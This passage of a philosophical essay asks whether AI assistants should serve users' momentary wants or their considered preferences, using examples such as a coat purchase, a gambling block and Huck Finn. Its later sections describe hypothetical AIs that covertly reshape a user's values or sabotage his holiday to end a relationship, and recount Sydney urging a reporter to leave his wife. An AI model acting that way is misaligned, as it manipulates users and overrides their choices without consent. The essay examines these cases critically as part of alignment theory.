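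Removing every error from a person's reasoning might still leave his choices inconsistent. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit according to which is displayed more prominently on a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, limitless reasoning power and complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If reasoning leaves the question open, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. A defender of the method could insist that a rational person must have a fixed ranking of cake and fruit, but SuperReasoner would then have to invent one, and it wouldn't be something Joe had wanted all along.

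Dividing the mind into system 1 and system 2 doesn't solve the problem. Infante and colleagues point out that slow deliberation evolved later than fast responses and may mainly support them, so we can't assume it has a complete set of preferences of its own. A model trained to predict what users would want on reflection may therefore give confident answers where no such preference exists. Infante and colleagues do accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to resolve inconsistencies in the patient's survey answers to reach a decision, which is reasonable if she doesn't claim to have discovered his hidden preferences.

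Several economists and philosophers have tried to keep the method without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful but thinks we can still ask what a person would prefer after ideal, well-informed reasoning from her current interests. Sugden replies, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (his 2018 book), that her sense of what matters may change with her surroundings, just as her choices do. If so, the starting point for ideal reasoning would change with her surroundings too.

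The critique is weaker when temptation leads people to act against their own plans. Joe never resolved to eat fruit, and the students had no plans about mugs. Infante and colleagues accept that a two-self model is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Sugden agrees with Thoma that failures of self-control are an exception, because a person may really hold a preference while she acts against it. The woman with the coat could be in that position. The critique is a serious objection to an assistant that constructs her "true" preferences from data, but a much smaller one to an assistant that enforces a limit she set herself.

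### Opportunity instead of satisfied preferences

If people have no consistent preferences to satisfy, economists need another measure of whether an arrangement serves them. Sugden proposes an opportunity criterion, under which having more options is in each person's interest, whether or not her choices among them are consistent. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30, when a saver can sensibly want the larger pension without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise, dementia care or re-homing stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without judging what should matter in her life.

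Sugden also rejects Frankfurt's idea that a person is autonomous only if she endorses the desires she acts on. For him, autonomy is simply her sense of being in control of her actions. Her choices come from ordinary human psychology, and he sees no other possible source. An assistant built on this view might tell the woman that another shop sells the coat for less, but it would never remove the coat from her options for her own good.

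*Taking psychology seriously* treats the criterion as a step in the right direction that leaves out too much psychology. One gap concerns commitment devices. Offering the woman a lock on her account gives her an extra option at breakfast, but if she uses it, she has one fewer option at night. A developer therefore narrows her morning choices by leaving out the lock, or her evening choices by including and enforcing it. "More is better" can't settle which of these matters, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between the planner and the doer. Sugden concedes that his book has little on people who acknowledge their own self-control problems, beyond what he calls "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are.

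Sugden's condition for correcting people's errors is that they accept they make them. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes insurers highlight the important clauses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules because, he argues, car buyers neglect running costs. Sugden replies that this argument requires buyers to believe this of themselves. The woman with the coat meets his condition at breakfast, when she says that she buys on impulse, but she may deny it at 11:30.

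### Coercion in the name of a real self

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was more concerned with what powerful people do once they believe in a hidden self. He described how the innocent idea that a free person is her own master can end in tyranny. If she masters herself, one part of her must rule and another obey. Philosophers identified the ruling part with reason and long-run calculation, and the other with impulse and immediate pleasure. Shefrin and Thaler later drew roughly the same distinction between the planner and the doer. Others then claimed to know what the ruling self wanted better than the person did, and some identified it with a church or a state. A government that accepts this can torture people and claim to be carrying out their will.

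Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to force people towards a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. In a 1962 television interview, published online with the drafts of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he also accepted limits on one person's freedom where it destroys another's. But he rejected the further claim that people have chosen what others force on them. He called this a "monstrous impersonation", because it equates what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

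An assistant that refuses to lift the limit can avoid the impersonation by truthfully telling the woman that it is following the instruction she gave in the morning instead of her present one. If it tells her that she doesn't really want the coat, it does what Berlin described on a small scale.

Berlin was writing about states, and a customer can leave a bank more easily than a citizen can leave a police state. He also presented the slide into tyranny as something that had happened in history, not as a logical necessity, and noted that the rival idea of liberty, as freedom from interference, can be abused in the same way if someone decides that only a person's "real" wishes deserve protection. People have long restrained their own impulses, for example by putting an alarm clock across the room, without this leading to tyranny. His warning is strongest where one company infers what its users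 really want, acts on that inference for millions of them and gives them no easy way to refuse.

### When impulse is wiser

None of these arguments requires impulses to be good, but *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses a case in which an impulse was good. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has helped Jim, a runaway slave, to escape. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck begins to feel guilty about Miss Watson, who owns Jim and has never harmed Huck. He decides to report Jim, feels immediate relief and paddles for the shore. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white, he tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He concludes that he was too weak to do the right thing.

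Bennett stresses that all of Huck's reasons favored reporting Jim. Huck had arguments about property and about what he owed Miss Watson, and only a sick feeling against them. After thinking about it, he endorsed reporting Jim, and he never came to believe that his reasoning was wrong. An assistant that acted on his considered judgment would have helped return Jim to slavery.

*Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that a person is sometimes more rational for acting against her own best judgement, known as *akrasia*, than she would be for following it, because the judgement may itself be badly irrational. Arpaly's example, recounted in *acting rationally* (2019), is Emily, a chemistry doctoral student who feels dissatisfied and unmotivated but judges that she should continue. Her dissatisfaction may be a response to real drawbacks she hasn't yet put into words.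 If so, quitting on impulse could be more rational than staying. If Emily had asked an assistant to keep her working, it should therefore treat her repeated avoidance of work as evidence about the plan as well as about her willpower.

Neither Arpaly nor Bennett recommends following impulse as a rule. Arpaly declines to advise people to act against their best judgement, and anyone who decided to take such advice would merely have changed her best judgement. Bennett refuses to give his sympathies "a blank cheque", since a mother who follows hers may keep a frightened, sick child away from the doctor. He values principles partly because they carry people through periods of depression or anger, when their feelings are at their worst. But he also wants feelings to correct principles, as they did for the poet Wilfred Owen, who could no longer believe after his experience of the First World War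 that it is sweet to die for one's country. Heinrich Himmler, in Bennett's account, felt some sympathy for his victims but overrode it on principle.

The novel is also an awkward example for defenders of momentary wants. Huck's affection for Jim had grown over a long journey, while his attack of conscience was sudden. Readers know that he chose well because they condemn slavery, and an assistant would need the same moral knowledge to tell his sick feeling from a cruel or greedy one. James Montmarquet has argued that Huck deserves no praise because he didn't believe that he should help Jim, but *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that argument. Either way, the case shows that reflection can make a choice worse, so an assistant can't assume that the more reflective of two requests is the better one.

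### Against benevolent AI

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, an essay for Palladium magazine, Perry (2023) applies similar ideas to AI. Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, thinks that people look for a fixed set of human values to give to machines because they fear that humans are too stupid, evil or insane to decide for themselves. In Perry's view, the values that people can put into words are accidents of culture, experience and trauma that change with the environment, and conscious reflection is neither competent nor entitled to rule over every desire. Perry argues that a protective machine would gradually take decisions away from people, and sees this happening already when someone asks ChatGPT about history and gets a patronising lecture.

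This argues against a guardian, but it doesn't follow that a machine should do whatever its user asks. Perry describes a person who keeps entering abusive relationships without realising it. Asked about their values, this person would sincerely say they want to feel safe and loved, but acting on those wishes as they stand would eventually do damage. Perry proposes a chatbot that helps people examine their feelings. In the essay's example, Jimmy comes home miserable after a girl didn't laugh at his jokes and types that everything sucks. The chatbot asks him what "everything" is and when he has felt this way before. Over time he learns to recognise "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought instead of a fact.

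Perry imagines this chatbot and reports no trial of it. Its designers would also have to decide which feelings to question, and if Jimmy only wanted sympathy, the chatbot would be mildly overriding his request. Perry objects to machines that supply the answers, which does not rule out machines that make their users think.

### Addiction, distress and wants that a system has stimulated

A man who has lost his savings to online betting asks his assistant to block every gambling site, then three weeks later asks it to remove the block. If he hates his craving, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict did, obeying the second request seems to serve the addiction rather than him. A defender of present choice can make an exception for him, as Infante and colleagues seem willing to do for the drug user, or can treat the block as a contract that binds him because he chose it, not because he was wiser at the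 time.

The contract reply would justify enforcing too many choices. Suppose the same man, drunk and furious, tells the assistant never to put through another call from his sister, whatever he says later. That is also an earlier choice to bind himself. If the gambling block should hold and the ban on his sister's calls shouldn't, the difference must lie in how he made each choice. He was sober when he asked for the block, and he knew what betting had cost him. Those are features of a considered preference, so the defender is relying on considered preferences to decide which contracts count.

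The principle is easier to defend for a smoker who is content to smoke. She has no second-order desire to quit and has not asked for help quitting, so an assistant that refused to order her cigarettes would be imposing someone else's idea of a good life.

Distress is harder to classify. Suppose a woman whose husband has just left asks her AI assistant at two in the morning to email her resignation and delete their photographs. She is in one of the states for which Bennett thought people need principles, and she may badly regret both acts. But another woman, equally upset, might ask for a taxi and a hotel room because she is afraid of her husband, and an assistant that waited for her to calm down could get her hurt. The two requests differ in the consequences of acting and of waiting. Defenders can fairly say that distress alone doesn't take away a person's authority over her own life. They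 can even accept that the assistant should ask a question or wait briefly before sending the resignation, as long as the decision remains hers.

The principle is hardest to defend when the system itself has stimulated the want. Suppose a shopping app has shown the woman the coat eleven times since supper, because its model predicts that she buys most readily when she is tired. The app has then partly caused her request at 11:30. If the company may treat that request as authoritative, it can produce the instructions it claims to obey. Sugden considers a milder example, in which the residents of a small town wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket because they fear it will change their preferences, but can't resist its range and prices. He concedes that his book didn't consider how such a shop might also change the preferences of people who never chose to go there.

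### What counts as unmanipulated choice

A defender can reply by limiting the principle to choices that nobody has manipulated. Berlin supports this limit, since he condemned manipulation as well as force, even when the manipulator means well. The defender can then reject both the app that creates the craving and the guardian who tricks the user out of it.

The limit needs a definition of manipulation. Infante and colleagues discuss the view of the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch that influence other than rational persuasion can reduce a person's control over her own evaluations. They object that this view treats ordinary psychology as an outside force acting on an inner reasoner. A defender who has used Infante and colleagues' critique to reject purified preferences therefore can't easily use Hausman and Welch's definition to support the principle.

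Another definition of manipulation would look only at what the influencing party did. Lying to a customer or hiding the purpose of a message would count, whatever she would want on reflection. This avoids any theory of her true preferences, but it misses too many cases. The well-meaning platform that Kleinberg and colleagues described deceived nobody and still kept its users longer than they wanted. The app in the coat example may not have lied either. The complaint is that it exploited her tiredness, and calling tiredness a weakness already assumes that her rested choices are better.

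A broader rule would discount every want that a system helped to create, including too many good ones. If a music app introduces a woman to Bach when she is forty, the system has stimulated that want too, and she may be grateful for it for the rest of her life. The obvious way to distinguish Bach from the coat is to ask her about each later, when nobody is selling her anything. Her answer would be a considered preference, and it would determine whether her momentary one should count.

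So the limit does bring back a test of considered preference, but a defender can keep the test narrow. It would apply only where there is a specific reason to doubt a request, such as a block the person set up herself or a sales campaign aimed at her when she is tired. It would also rely on what she has said she wants, not on a model's guess about what a wiser version of her would want, which avoids much of what Berlin and Infante and colleagues object to. But if she has never said anything about the want in question, the assistant must either follow a request it has reason to doubt or start guessing.

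## The case for serving considered preferences

The gambler who asks for his betting sites back is the central case for people who think an AI should serve considered preferences, though he is an awkward exception for defenders of present choice. Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict helps explain why he is central.

Frankfurt's 1971 paper describes an unwilling addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act, which Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. In forming it, he makes that desire more truly his own and withdraws from the other. An assistant that orders the drug gives him something he wants, but it also helps him act on the desire he is fighting.

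A second-order desire is a volition only if the person wants to act on the desire they want to have. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but does not want to take the drug. If he told an assistant that he wanted to crave the drug and the assistant ordered a dose, it would be acting against his wishes. The assistant needs to know which desire he wants to act on.

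The argument extends to less dramatic conflicts because an assistant strengthens whichever desire it serves. When the woman with the coat has two conflicting desires, there has to be some basis for choosing which one to serve. The time of day is a poor reason to favour one, and the developer's taste is a worse reason. Her own view of which desire should win is a better basis because it is at least hers.

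An assistant that served people's considered preferences would still go along with most of their impulses, such as ordering pizza on a Friday. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that people value some activities only because they have appetites for them. Someone who never felt hungry and lived on tasteless capsules would have lost something worth having.

### What behaviour can show

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for beneficial machines in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

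Li (2021) argues in *Free Will and Machines* that a machine that learns preferences from behaviour has no capacity to understand second-order desires. Russell means "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, but Li replies that behaviour reveals only *effective* desires, the ones that move a person to act. A machine that watches an addict take a drug every day will conclude that he wants it. If its job is to satisfy that preference efficiently, it may stop offering him a choice and put the drug straight into his body.

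The machine could ask the addict what he wants to want. Li replies that a second-order desire becomes an effective first-order desire as soon as it leads someone to act, even if he only answers a question. This only changes the label, since the machine has still learned that the addict wants to quit. Li also replies that some desires will remain that no question brings out. That is correct, but it shows that the machine's knowledge will be incomplete, as a close friend's is.

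An addict's struggle is also behaviour. Frankfurt's unwilling addict tries everything he thinks might help, so he may delete his dealer's number or ring a clinic. His daily drug use can't distinguish him from a contented addict, but suppose that in a given month 30% of unwilling addicts delete the number and 3% of contented ones do. If a machine starts with even odds and sees one deletion, the probability that the man is unwilling becomes

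$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.03} \approx 0.91$$

This inference can be wrong. Frankfurt's wanton addict can also want to refrain, without caring which desire he acts on, and he might delete the number on a bad morning. Li's "no capacity" is therefore too strong a claim about behaviour in general, but it fits a system that records only consumption.

Li's other example is a reader who clicks mostly on liberal news. The app stops showing him conservative articles, so when he later decides he ought to read some, he has none to click on. Li recommends that the app always stay somewhat uncertain about his preferences, for example by choosing at least one article in twenty regardless of what he seems to prefer. The reader can then act on his new wish, and the app can learn from it. This helps the reader because he lacked only the option, but it does little for the addict,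 who has the option to refuse every day and never manages to.

### What is wrong with revealed preferences

Even if a machine could infer people's preferences perfectly from their behaviour, we would still need a reason for it to act on them. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences provide much of a reason, and calls them at best a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy. One problem is that people, like the gambler, reveal preferences for things that harm them. Gabriel also describes two problems unrelated to self-control.

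Some preferences concern other people. A man may want his neighbours to change their private lives, or want a colleague to fail painfully. If an AI counts these preferences automatically, it gives him power over people who never agreed to that.

Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may accept deprivation more easily than people from fortunate backgrounds. If discrimination has lowered a woman's expectations so that she applies only for badly paid jobs, a careers assistant trained on her applications will keep suggesting them.

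Using informed preferences helps with some of these problems more than others. Better information might lead the woman to apply for other jobs, but she would still have low expectations when she reflected on her options. It wouldn't necessarily make the man less malicious. Some philosophers reply that full rationality also rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass at the expense of health and friendships. Gabriel finds this idea of rationality too disputed to build on.

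Gabriel considers a person's interests, or welfare, a more promising target because people broadly agree on the core elements of a good life. An AI that served someone's interests wouldn't help them harm themselves. But theft may be in a person's interest, and that doesn't make it permissible. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles that leave room for a person's own direction within limits. One example is the philosopher John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others.

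The gambler's request to remove the block shows how Gabriel's six targets can lead to different actions.

| What the AI aligns with | What it does about the block | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Removes it | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose of an instruction |
| Expressed intentions | Removes it, if he means what he says | Intentions can be irrational or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | Removes it, since he has bet for years | They can be self-harming, directed at others or adapted to hardship |
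| Informed preferences | Probably keeps it | Someone has to correct the preferences he shows |
| Interests | Probably keeps it | His interests don't settle what he may do to others |
| Values | Depends on the principles | People disagree about the principles and who should choose them |

Considered preferences, like informed ones, can settle a conflict within one person, but they need an outside limit when acting on them would harm others.

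### Discarding mistakes and extrapolating wishes

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a way to learn from people's choices without trusting every choice. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they separate the options from the conditions of choice, such as the time of day or the order of a menu. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if, under any conditions, she never chooses the second when the first is available. If all the choices of the woman with the coat count, neither buying it nor saving the money is unambiguously better, because she favours saving at breakfast and buying at 11:30.

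An observer may disregard a person's choice only with independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their behavior doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car.

If the shopping app had displayed the price as £18 instead of £180, the observer could discard the woman's late choice, and saving would rank higher. If she read the price correctly and simply wanted the coat, both choices count, and the method doesn't rank them. Changing her mind is not itself evidence of a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel argued in 2004 that there is evidence of such mistakes in addiction, because cues associated with a drug can lead the brain to overestimate the pleasure the drug will bring.

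The method often gives no answer, which is inconvenient when an assistant must act soon. But the inner-rational-agent critique applies less to this method than to attempts to reconstruct what a hidden rational self would choose, because the method mainly removes faulty evidence.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that a very powerful AI predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky starts with a simpler case, in which Fred points to box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a friend who knows this would serve Fred better by giving him box B.

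Yudkowsky describes several things that could make such a prediction a poor basis for action. *Spread* is how uncertain the prediction is, and *muddle* is how far a person's extrapolated wishes contradict one another. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. The distance is short for Fred, who will agree as soon as someone opens the boxes. But if an AI predicted that a wiser version of a woman would leave her husband, she might have no way to check. Berlin's objection to claiming that someone has chosen what she would choose if she were different therefore becomes stronger as the distance grows. An everyday assistant can avoid much of the problem by telling the user what it knows and letting her reconsider.

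### Keeping the ability to choose

Present intentions may also be a poor guide because an AI can help create them. Mitelut and colleagues (2024) argue in the position paper *Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* that truthfulness and following human intent are not enough, and that an AI should also preserve people's long-term agency, roughly their ability to go on choosing and pursuing their own goals. They think developers may have to optimise for this explicitly as a separate objective.

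A man who uses an AI assistant to plan his free evenings could lose agency without ever being unhappy with it. Each month the assistant stops suggesting the activity he chooses least, and he agrees because he hardly misses it. If he starts with ten activities, he has one left after nine months. The assistant has followed his intent at every step, but he may no longer have the friends or skills to do anything else.

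Asking the man to reflect each month might not prevent this, because he could reasonably endorse each small change. People's later judgements are worth following only if they have some experience of alternatives, so defenders of considered preferences have a reason to protect the conditions for reflection as well as its results.

Mitelut and colleagues have also argued that people lack biological and psychological defences against losing agency, and that AI systems must increasingly judge which interactions preserve it. In simple simulations, they showed how people can lose agency by following the recommendations of agents that learn by trial and error. The simulations show that this process is possible, but not how often it happens to people.

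Preserving agency can also conflict with considered preferences. A woman who enters a convent gives up many options, perhaps after years of reflection. An AI that discouraged her in order to keep her options open would overrule the kind of judgement it was supposed to protect. It would have a better case for intervening with the man, since he never decided to give up nine of his ten activities.

### Why a higher-order desire should win

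Frankfurt gives second-order desires a special status, and Watson asks where that status comes from. A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without explaining why the others should give way. A person could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as a wanton is to which first-order desire wins. If it takes a third-order desire to give the second-order one authority, the third-order desire needs a fourth-order one, and so on.

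Frankfurt anticipated this regress and argued that a decisive commitment can end it. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has already decided that there are no more questions to ask about his higher-order desires. Watson considers this reply arbitrary, since refusing to ask more questions doesn't show that the last answer had any authority. And if commitment is what ends the regress, the levels of desire are unnecessary, because a person can commit himself directly to a course of action.

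Watson distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with a racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and aims she would describe as part of a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. People normally ask what is worth doing, not which desires they want to have. An assistant could likewise ask the woman what she thinks is worth doing with £180, instead of whether she wants to want the coat.

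This account also rules out some desires that look like considered preferences. Watson describes someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it out of guilt even though he sees no justification for staying married. An assistant that treated this guilt as his considered view would be following his upbringing rather than his judgement.

Values also need some connection to what a person does. Watson argues that if someone is never inclined to act on a supposed value in appropriate circumstances, this is evidence that he doesn't hold it. If a man has talked for ten years about learning Greek but has never opened the textbook on a free evening, his assistant has little reason to interrupt the football he is watching to suggest that he study.

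Watson's account resolves much of his own objection. He argues that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others, and that if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. Her values as a whole therefore have a claim to represent her that a passing desire lacks. But this doesn't make any particular value correct, so an AI can be loyal to a person by serving her considered preferences even when her choices are bad. Huck Finn's beliefs about property, for example, were part of his standpoint when he decided to report Jim.

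### When reflection gives different answers

A person can reflect carefully on two days and reach opposite conclusions. Sometimes this happens because, as Watson notes, a desire can colour someone's judgement, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. At 11:30 p.m. the woman may sincerely say that the coat is a good investment. If she denies this at breakfast and again the following afternoon, the assistant has some reason to distrust what she says at night.

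But her answers may also vary when she is rested, sober and away from shops. Suppose she would choose the flat over the coat on 90% of calm days. An assistant that asks her once gets her less common answer 10% of the time. If it asks on five independent calm days and follows the majority, it ends up with that answer less than 1% of the time. If she would choose the flat on only 55% of calm days, asking five times lowers the chance of following her less common answer only from 45% to about 41%, and she may have no settled preference for the assistant to discover.

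A defender can accept this. Frankfurt allows that an unresolved conflict between second-order desires may leave a person without any preference about which desire should move her to act. If the woman reaches no clear answer on reflection, her reflection gives the assistant no reason to refuse her latest request. Considered preferences would then settle fewer cases than their defenders might hope, but they would still settle the unwilling addict's case, because he opposes his craving every time he thinks about it.

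### The anchoring problem

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers personalised AI advisers, which help users live by their own values instead of a built-in creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. Such an adviser would use what a person says, and perhaps records of what he does, to build one model of who he is and another of who he hopes to become. It would then recommend whatever seems likely to bring him closer to the second.

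A user's aspirations can be vague or contradictory, and they change. The *anchoring problem* is the difficulty of deciding which version of them to follow. An adviser can "chase the horizon" by adopting the user's current aspirations, or "drop anchor" by holding to the original ones.

In one of Lang's examples, a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a family who offer him a meat dish. His adviser reminds him of the person he hopes to be, and he replies that he doesn't recognise himself in that description. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, the man may have changed, or he may still hold the value and deny it because living up to it is hard. Saying that he *never* cared about vegetarianism suggests a misunderstanding, and saying that he *no longer* cares suggests a change, but someone making excuses, even to himself, could say either.

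More conversation doesn't always make it clear whether a user is expressing an impulse or a considered preference. Lang discusses a user who rejects utilitarianism after his adviser gives him utilitarian advice that he finds too demanding. He may have discovered a good objection to the theory, or he may just want to keep his money. The adviser may encourage weakness of will if it accepts his new position without question, but it may hold him to values he has outgrown if it doesn't accept it.

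Lang's answer draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes people in such conflicts as having a dominant outlook, which they endorse when they deliberate, and a subordinate one, which supplies their reasons when they give in. Lang thinks an adviser should support the dominant outlook by default but stay open to challenges, since the subordinate one may be an aspiration that the person doesn't yet understand. He proposes resolving these cases through "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons.

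How much evidence an adviser needs before it accepts a change should depend on the cost of being wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that the person has really changed. Let $a$ be the harm of holding a changed person to his old aim, and $b$ the harm of indulging a temporary lapse. Accepting the change does less expected harm when $qa > (1-q)b$, which is the same as

$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

For the vegetarian's dinner, the two harms may be about equal, so the adviser should accept the change if it is more likely than not to be real. If indulging a lapse would do the gambler nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping the block, the adviser should be more than 90% sure the change is real before lifting the block. But the size of each harm depends partly on what the gambler values. If he has truly come to see betting as a pleasure worth paying for, he will put $b$, the harm of indulging a lapse,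 much lower than he did when he asked for the block. The adviser therefore can't weigh the harms without already relying on one of the two outlooks the adviser is trying to choose between.

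## The case against serving any one part of the self

An adviser that can't choose between two outlooks without relying on one of them might try not to choose. On this view, siding with the planner is as one-sided as siding with the impulse. If an assistant enforced every instruction the woman with the coat gave at breakfast, whatever she said later, it would be asymmetrically aligned with her, even though it favoured the sensible part of her.

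Defenders of the planner can reply that it isn't just another part, because in Shefrin and Thaler's model its satisfaction depends on how all the doers fare, including the one who wants the coat. But this is true only because Shefrin and Thaler defined the planner that way, and real plans can be narrower. A lawyer who resolves in January to work every weekend until she makes partner may have given no weight to what she will want on those weekends. If she wants to go swimming one Saturday in June, an assistant that keeps her at her desk serves her plan, but not necessarily every self it affects.

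### A person as parts and a rule

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that proposals for aligning AI usually neglect conflict within a person. They suggest testing any definition of alignment by asking whether a person would count as aligned with herself under it. They think the answer for most definitions is unclear or no.

Their toy model of a person has three components:

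- *parts*, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, with different goals, some of which behave like agents and some of which don't;
- a shared *world model*, which is the person's picture of how things are and what her actions would lead to;
- an *aggregation mechanism*, $\Sigma$, which turns what the parts want into actions, given the world model.

In the coat example, one part wants the flat and another wants the coat, and both have the same information about the price and her savings. $\Sigma$ is whatever process in her determines what she does, and it gives one result at breakfast and another at 11:30. "What she wants" could mean what the individual parts want, the output of $\Sigma$, or the output of a better process that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no part could do better without another doing worse. If she spends an hour dithering between a book and her phone and enjoys neither, $\Sigma$ isn't Pareto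 optimal, and by that standard she is not aligned with herself.

### Aligning with the output, the parts or the whole

The simplest approach is for an AI to follow a person's output, such as her instructions, clicks or ratings, without considering what inside her produces it. Kulveit and Hadshar expect the rule that combines her parts into that output to neglect some of them, just as voting systems represent voters imperfectly. An AI that follows the output neglects the same parts. In learning to predict her output, a capable AI may also learn how her parts combine to produce it, and it could then win more approval by changing the parts.

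In one example, a person asks an AI assistant for help with being more productive at work. The assistant works out that friends, family, sport and art compete with work for the person's attention, and that making the person stop caring about them would probably free some of it, at least for a while. It may understand that this isn't what the person "really" wants, but it is aligned with the request, so it goes ahead. The person could have made this request after calm reflection rather than on impulse, so an assistant that serves considered goals could do the same damage.

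A developer could instead have the AI learn what each part wants and combine those wants better than the person does. The AI might bargain on the parts' behalf, or simulate a much longer deliberation than the person has time for. The result may conflict with the decision the person would actually have reached. In Kulveit and Hadshar's other example, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with a partner. After simulating years of internal dialogue, the AI concludes that the person stays in the relationship only from fear of living alone and would, on reflection, want to leave, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a row that will end the relationship.

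The AI might be right about the fear, but the fear was also one of the parts of the self, and the person's own way of deciding gave it more weight than the AI's method did. The AI also acted on its conclusion without mentioning it, so the person had no chance to disagree.

A third approach is to train a large model on everything a person says and does, so that it represents the parts, the world model and the rule together. Kulveit and Hadshar think this resembles what large language models already do, and what developers will get if they ignore the problem. This becomes a problem when the AI reasons further than the person could, because some values are harder to compute than others. A wish for something sweet is much easier to extend to new situations than a wish to be a good father, so a system could satisfy the first in great detail and oversimplify the second. Its behavior may then depend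 more on how it extended the person's wants than on the wants themselves.

Whether an AI seems aligned can depend on which of a person's wants it is judged against. Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Presumably he wanted to stay married, so most people took this as a clear case of misalignment. But he had also come for a memorable story. He got one and published it, and he didn't leave his wife. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that unless a developer has an explicit view of how an AI should handle conflicting wants, almost any behaviour can count as aligned under some definition. They don't claim that Sydney was cleverly giving the reporter what he wanted.

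### Bargaining over an evening

Bargaining sounds like a fair way to treat the parts of a person equally. Suppose, for example, that a man has three free hours each evening, and part of him wants to read while another part wants to scroll through a feed. At present, he reads for half an hour, scrolls for an hour and a half, and loses an hour to indecision. His assistant could save the lost hour by suggesting a plan, but it would have to decide how to divide that hour between reading and scrolling.

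It isn't enough to require that neither part ends up worse off. Any plan that wastes no time and gives between 0.5 and 1.5 hours to reading passes that test. The mathematician John Nash proposed a more definite rule, which is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. If each part's satisfaction equals its hours, with $r$ for reading and $f$ for the feed, the assistant should maximise

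$$(r - 0.5)(f - 1.5) \quad \text{where} \quad r + f = 3$$

Replacing $f$ with $3 - r$ gives $(r - 0.5)(1.5 - r)$, which is highest at $r = 1$. Reading therefore gets 1 hour and the feed gets 2. Each part gains half an hour, and the product is 0.25. An equal split of 1.5 hours each would leave the feed with no gain, so the product would be zero.

The rule can be applied without deciding how the pleasure of an hour of reading compares with that of an hour on the feed. If the assistant multiplied all of one part's satisfaction scores by ten, every product of the parts' scores would also be ten times larger, and the best split would stay the same.

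But the feed starts with a lead of one hour and keeps it. The bargain takes the man's present habits as the fallback, however he formed them. Suppose the company behind the feed had already made it harder to put down, so that he scrolled for 2.25 hours, read for 0.25 and dithered for 0.5. The same rule would then give the feed 2.5 hours and reading 0.5. The company could therefore increase the feed's share of a fair bargain by changing the man's habits before the bargaining starts.

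If the assistant instead used a fallback in which both parts started from zero, each would get 1.5 hours. But choosing that fallback means deciding that the man's habits should carry no weight, and the bargaining was supposed to avoid such judgements about the parts. Kulveit and Hadshar say it's unclear whether a more advanced rule would, or should, preserve the existing balance between a person's parts. They suspect that specifying a good bargaining process is the original problem restated.

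Bargaining also gives every part a share, including parts that may deserve none. If the football father's anger is included in the bargain, the fair compromise might be to write to ten families instead of thirty. A rule against harming other people could exclude his anger, but not the part of a depressed man that thinks he doesn't deserve friends, and few people would want an assistant to compromise with that part.

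### When better predictions gain weight

Nash's rule preserves the stronger part's lead, but other rules can widen it. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, it must tend, over time, to prioritize the party whose beliefs best predict what it observes.

This happens because parties who disagree about the future are willing to bet on it. Each will accept a rule that gives more weight to whoever predicts correctly, since each expects to be right. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability it gave to what happened.

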